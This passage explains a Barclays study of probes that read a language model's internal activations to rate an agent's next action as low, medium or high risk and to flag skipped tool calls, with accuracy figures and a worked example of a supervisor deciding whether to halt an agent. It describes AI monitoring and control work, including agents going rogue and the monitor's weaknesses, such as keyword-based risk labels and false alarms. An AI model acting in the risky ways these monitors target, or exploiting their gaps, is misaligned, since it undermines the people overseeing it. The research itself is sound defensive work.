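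In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at the British bank Barclays, looked for such evidence in a language model's activations just before it acted. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The trade publication Risk.net covered the bank's work on this problem in October (*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, 2026).

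The method first uses a program called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, some of which people can interpret, such as one that responds to passwords and logins. Two simple classifiers, called probes, then use these features. One estimates whether the agent needs an outside tool at this step, for example to fetch a price or run a risk calculation. The other rates the next action as low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater envisage a monitor that would use the ratings to allow the action, send it to a person, run it in an isolated test environment or block it.

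The tests used two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The risk probe was right in 90.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. These figures overstate how well it detects risk, because most of the actions were low risk and a probe that always answered "low" would have scored about 89% and 87%. For GPT-OSS, the probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and rated 17 of the 20 it missed as low risk. For Gemma, it caught 61 of 89.

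A signal this imperfect could still help the hypothetical supervisor. The GPT-OSS probe flagged 71% of high-risk actions and about 2% of the rest. Suppose a monitor could detect a harmful cause just as accurately, and the supervisor starts with *q* at 5%. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are harmful, and the monitor flags about 36 of them. It also flags about 21 of the 950 harmless ones. A flag therefore raises *q* to about 63%, while no flag lowers it to about 1.5%. With a threshold of 5%, the supervisor should halt the agent if there is a flag and let it run if there isn't.

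That accuracy is an assumption, because the Barclays probe does not detect harmful intent or bad strategies. The researchers classed actions by keywords, so "high risk" covers actions such as logging in, sending messages and running dangerous commands. A sensible trade and a ruinous one might get the same rating. If an agent took 1,000 harmless actions in a day, a 2% error rate would also give the supervisor about 20 false alarms.

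The other probe may be more useful for trading in the near term. In a replay of test tasks, GPT-OSS skipped 34% of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those omissions. A trading agent that skips a compliance check or a risk calculation makes the same kind of mistake, and a monitor could hold the order until the agent runs it.

Both probes need recalibrating for new tools, and the risk probe adapted less well to a second set of tasks. A simpler probe that read the raw activations was more accurate on the original test data. Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder because it shows the reviewer which features triggered a warning. Any version needs access to the model's activations, which a firm that rents a closed model normally cannot see, so the provider would have to run the monitor or share its readings.
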